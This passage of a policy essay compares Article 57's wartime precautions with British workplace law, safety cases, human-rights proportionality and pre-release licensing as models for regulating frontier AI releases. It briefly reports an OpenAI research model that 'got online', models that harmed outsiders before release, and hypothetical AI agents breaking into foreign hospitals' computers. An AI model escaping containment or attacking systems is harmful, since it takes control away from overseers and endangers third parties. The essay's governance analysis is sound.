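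Human rights law does not fill the gap directly, because it binds states rather than companies. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses, but they have no legal duty to do so. Druzin and colleagues argue that states must therefore regulate developers to protect the right to life, even where the danger is uncertain or distant. In a case against Australia, the Human Rights Committee considered a threat to life from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. Extending the same duty to extinction by AI is Druzin and colleagues' own argument, which no court has yet adopted.

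Developers have a better claim based on expertise, since they usually know their models better than any official does. But Judge Weeramantry argued in a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice that, because the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it, that party should have to prove that the activity is safe. The court has not adopted this as a general rule, but the reasoning is sound. Superior knowledge is a reason to make a developer explain itself, but it does not show how much risk other people should accept.

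In their work on autonomous weapons, Blanchard and colleagues argue that specialists can estimate the size of a risk, but that how much risk to tolerate depends on the values and goals of the community that bears it. They want a forum of many affected groups to decide how much is tolerable. Developers have not always asked others to help decide this, and in the scorecard for one company, Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators about what level of risk was acceptable.

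This difference can be fixed, but not by a company alone. A public body would have to set the level of acceptable risk and be able to refuse a release that exceeded it. The developer would supply the evidence and could choose to set a stricter limit.

Even then, it would be unclear which public the body represented. Blanchard and colleagues warn that the relevant community is much harder to define internationally than within one country. An American regulator could approve a model that people use, or suffer from, in Kenya, where nobody had voted for the regulator. Human rights bodies do hold states responsible for some threats to life that begin on their territory and harm people abroad, so the regulator would at least have to count Kenyan deaths. Kenya could refuse to let the company offer the model there, but that would not protect Kenyans from an attack launched with it elsewhere.

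## How other safety rules compare

A developer or legislator could borrow from peacetime law on dangerous activities instead of from Article 57. The most plausible alternatives are British workplace law, the safety case, the human-rights test of proportionality, and licensing before release.

### Reasonably practicable

British employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal gave the phrase its meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Part of an underground road in a South Wales colliery had collapsed and killed a miner. Only about half of the road had supports, and the Board argued that shoring up every road in its mines would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion"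 to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown such a disproportion. Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

A precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is therefore still compulsory. The courts have not said exactly how much more, but British nuclear inspectors have used factors of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones as a starting point. At a factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to £10 million to prevent harm valued at £1 million.

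This test can settle choices that Article 57(3) leaves open because the options offer very different advantages. In the earlier worked example, replacing open weights with strictly filtered public access gave up 106 points of advantage to prevent 82 points of harm. If the lost advantage counts as the sacrifice, the ratio is about 1.3, which is not grossly disproportionate, so the developer could not publish the weights. Restricting the model further, to vetted users, would give up 54 points of advantage to prevent 7 points of harm, a ratio of almost 8. A factor of 3 would permit public access, and a factor of 10 would forbid it. A single factor replaces both *s* and *k*. However, British practice mostly counts the cost to the company as the sacrifice, not what its customers lose.

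British law is also stricter about proof. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a company on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, added upper limits on risk in its 2001 guidance. It regards the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A model with a 0.1% annual chance of killing ten million people would be at five times that limit, whatever its benefits. But the regulator wrote the limit for industrial sites, where engineers can often estimate failure rates from experience, and nobody can yet do that for a frontier model.

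Most employers don't need approval to start work. An inspector can order the work to stop, but only after finding a serious danger.

### The safety case

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write a safety case for each installation and get the regulator to accept it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to deployment in a given context, so a safety case for giving a model to 50 vetted laboratories would not cover a public release.

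OpenAI published its guidelines for frontier training on 28 September 2026, eight days after its research model got online. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team must reply before senior managers review the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument, staff must immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

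The dissent report improves on Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report because the team has to answer it. OpenAI still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to internal use to public release, so a safety case could continue to cover a model after training.

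The company would still be judging its own argument. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the Straits Times' reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that when two employees warned about weak security, executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release schedule. A dissent report would have recorded those objections, but the same executives could have overruled them.

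Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Even a good safety case depends on a standard set elsewhere. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no "unacceptable risk", which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. A developer could also prove that a model is acceptably safe even though a much safer version would have been just as useful.

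### Human rights and due diligence

When a state restricts a right such as privacy, courts in many countries ask whether the state has a legitimate aim, whether the measure can advance that aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure would be enough (necessity), and whether the gain justifies the intrusion (balance).

In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an 11-year-old boy whose fingerprints and DNA the English police had kept after he was acquitted of attempted robbery. The court accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate aim, but held that keeping such records indefinitely, whatever the offence, did not strike a fair balance. It noted that Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted adults only in violent or sexual cases, and for a limited time.

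The necessity step resembles the duty to choose the least harmful means. Article 57 has no equivalent to the legitimate-aim step, because it applies to both sides whatever they are fighting for. A developer that adopted the legitimate-aim step would have to explain why people need the model before discussing how to release it safely.

The test binds states, so its most direct use in AI policy would be against a government that blocks a model. It would probably favour Anthropic if applied to the export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, but the controls would fail on suitability if weaker models could write the same exploit, and on necessity because requiring a better classifier would have been less drastic.

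States also have duties to prevent harm by others. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors in 1946. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It based the duty to warn partly on considerations of humanity that are "even more exacting in peace than in war". This reasoning is a good argument that a wartime duty to warn is not too demanding for a company selling software.

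Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that similar duties of due diligence apply to AI. On their reading, a state must act against threats to other states' rights that it knows or should know come from its territory, even if private groups are responsible. They suggest that states may have to require impact assessments, test systems, keep overseeing them and regulate their use. For example, if an American company's AI agents kept breaking into foreign hospitals' computers, the United States could not excuse itself by saying it had never looked. But due diligence is a standard of conduct, so a state that took reasonable steps would not be responsible just because the harm happened. The standard also does not settle whether an individual developer should release a particular model.

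### Licensing before release

An aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new airliner, and the regulator can ground the aircraft later. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a similar system for frontier models in June 2026. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

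Regulators weigh a medicine's side effects against its benefits, so they may approve a cancer drug with effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Amodei's test sets a ceiling on risk instead, and would rule out a model based on its risks alone.

In November Amodei rejected a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and instead outlined five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, fills in much of the detail:

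- Risk assessment. Developers would assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Testing and auditing. A public agency or licensed third party would test models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.
- Embedded evaluators. Outsiders would have access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
- A speed limit. Developers would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
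- Pacing. An agency would hold back models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power used for research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer.

Parekh says testing and pacing together come close to a licence to train. This combination goes well beyond the June proposal, which concerned deployment, and it suits the incidents of 2026 better, because several models harmed outsiders before release.

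The proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a strong reason not to let Anthropic write the thresholds, but it also supports giving the decision to someone outside the companies. Legislation may become easier in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House could still resist.

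A regulator can depend too heavily on the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The United States has no licensing law for AI models that would give a regulator a similar power over their developers.

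Speed is the other difficulty. Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators. A developer that updates its models every few weeks could not wait even several months for approval.

### The five rules side by side

The safety-case column describes OpenAI's guidelines, and the licensing column mostly describes aircraft.

| | Precautions in attack | Reasonably practicable | Safety case | Human-rights test | Licensing |
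|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Prosecutors, for a war crime; otherwise often unclear | The employer | The team that wants to train the model | The state | The manufacturer |
| Is there a duty to minimise harm? | Yes, as far as feasible | Yes, until the cost is grossly disproportionate | Only if the safety standard includes one | Yes, by using the least intrusive measure that works | Not in general; the product must meet set standards |
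| Is there a ceiling on harm? | It rises with the military advantage | In the regulator's guidance | It depends on what "acceptably safe" means | Absolute for a few rights, such as freedom from torture | Yes, in the safety standards |
| Is there a duty to stop? | Yes, for those carrying out the attack | Yes, and inspectors can order it | Yes, if a new problem may invalidate the case | Yes, once the measure is no longer justified | Yes, if the regulator withdraws approval |
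| Who approves? | The commander | Usually the employer | Senior managers, each with a veto | Officials or legislators, with courts reviewing later | The regulator |
| How does it handle uncertainty? | A doubtful person counts as a civilian | Employers should err towards safety | A dissenter challenges the argument | Courts allow the state some discretion | No approval until the evidence is sufficient |

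### What Article 57 adds

The main attraction of Article 57 is that someone in a hurry can follow it. British law puts one broad duty on the employer and mostly leaves the company to decide who does what. Article 57 splits the work into short steps and assigns them to the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack. A manager with an hour to approve an urgent release could check the facts, look for a safer option, and refuse if the remaining harm would be excessive. The human-rights test also has ordered steps, but judges often apply it years after the decision.

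Article 57 also gives the duty to stop to whoever is closest to the danger. Regulators can ground an aircraft, but the pilot may learn of a problem before they do. OpenAI's guidelines come close to Article 57, though the company wrote them itself and they cover only training. A developer that adopted Article 57 would apply the duty to public deployment too, and staff could stop a deployment without waiting for the person who approved it.

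The law of precautions also sets out a clearer duty to warn than most of the alternatives do. A licence or safety case mainly informs regulators and managers, but the likely victims of a model used for hacking include hospitals that have never dealt with its developer. The *Corfu Channel* duty to warn does protect outsiders, but it binds only states.

The idea of choosing a less dangerous target is not very distinctive, because British regulations already require employers to replace dangerous things with less dangerous ones. A developer could get much the same rule from workplace law.

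Article 57 is weakest on approval, because the commander who wants an attack can also approve it. The most valuable feature to borrow from the other safety rules is therefore the independent approver that licensing requires.

### Combining them

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. British nuclear plants combine three of these rules: the operator needs a licence, must maintain a safety case, and must still reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The regulator can order a reactor to shut down.

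A similar combination could work for AI. A public body would set the ceilings and license major releases, and developers would apply with a safety case that compared the safer options. The steps from Article 57 would govern small updates, incidents and urgent decisions between licences. But AI systems are more numerous than nuclear plants and change faster, so the regulator would need far more staff for each product or would have to license a range of updates in advance.

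Some of the parts would conflict. "Feasible" and "reasonably practicable" would both apply to the same safeguard, and a developer would cite whichever was easier to satisfy. The law should use "reasonably practicable", the British test, for safeguards because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. The ceilings would also have to apply before any benefits are weighed.

Licensing would hinder the urgent release of a model to people repairing a software flaw. Medicines regulators have a partial solution. In December 2020 the United States authorised Covid vaccines for emergency use before full approval, under conditions it could change or revoke. An emergency licence for a model could cover only named defenders and expire after a few weeks.

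A licence could also weaken the duty to keep watching for dangers. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims by patients the device had injured. A developer with similar protection would have less reason to look for dangers the regulator had missed. According to Parekh, Amodei's November proposal would avoid this by keeping companies liable even when they comply.

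The hardest conflict is over who bears the burden of proof. If tests cannot settle whether a model is too dangerous, a licensing body should refuse it, because the developer has not shown that it is safe. But under the human-rights test, a state that restricts people's access to information must justify the restriction. A court could let the regulator rely on the gap in the developer's evidence but still require the regulator to consider a restriction narrower than a ban. Vetted users might then get the model while testing continued, and the developer would have to produce better evidence before releasing it to anyone else.
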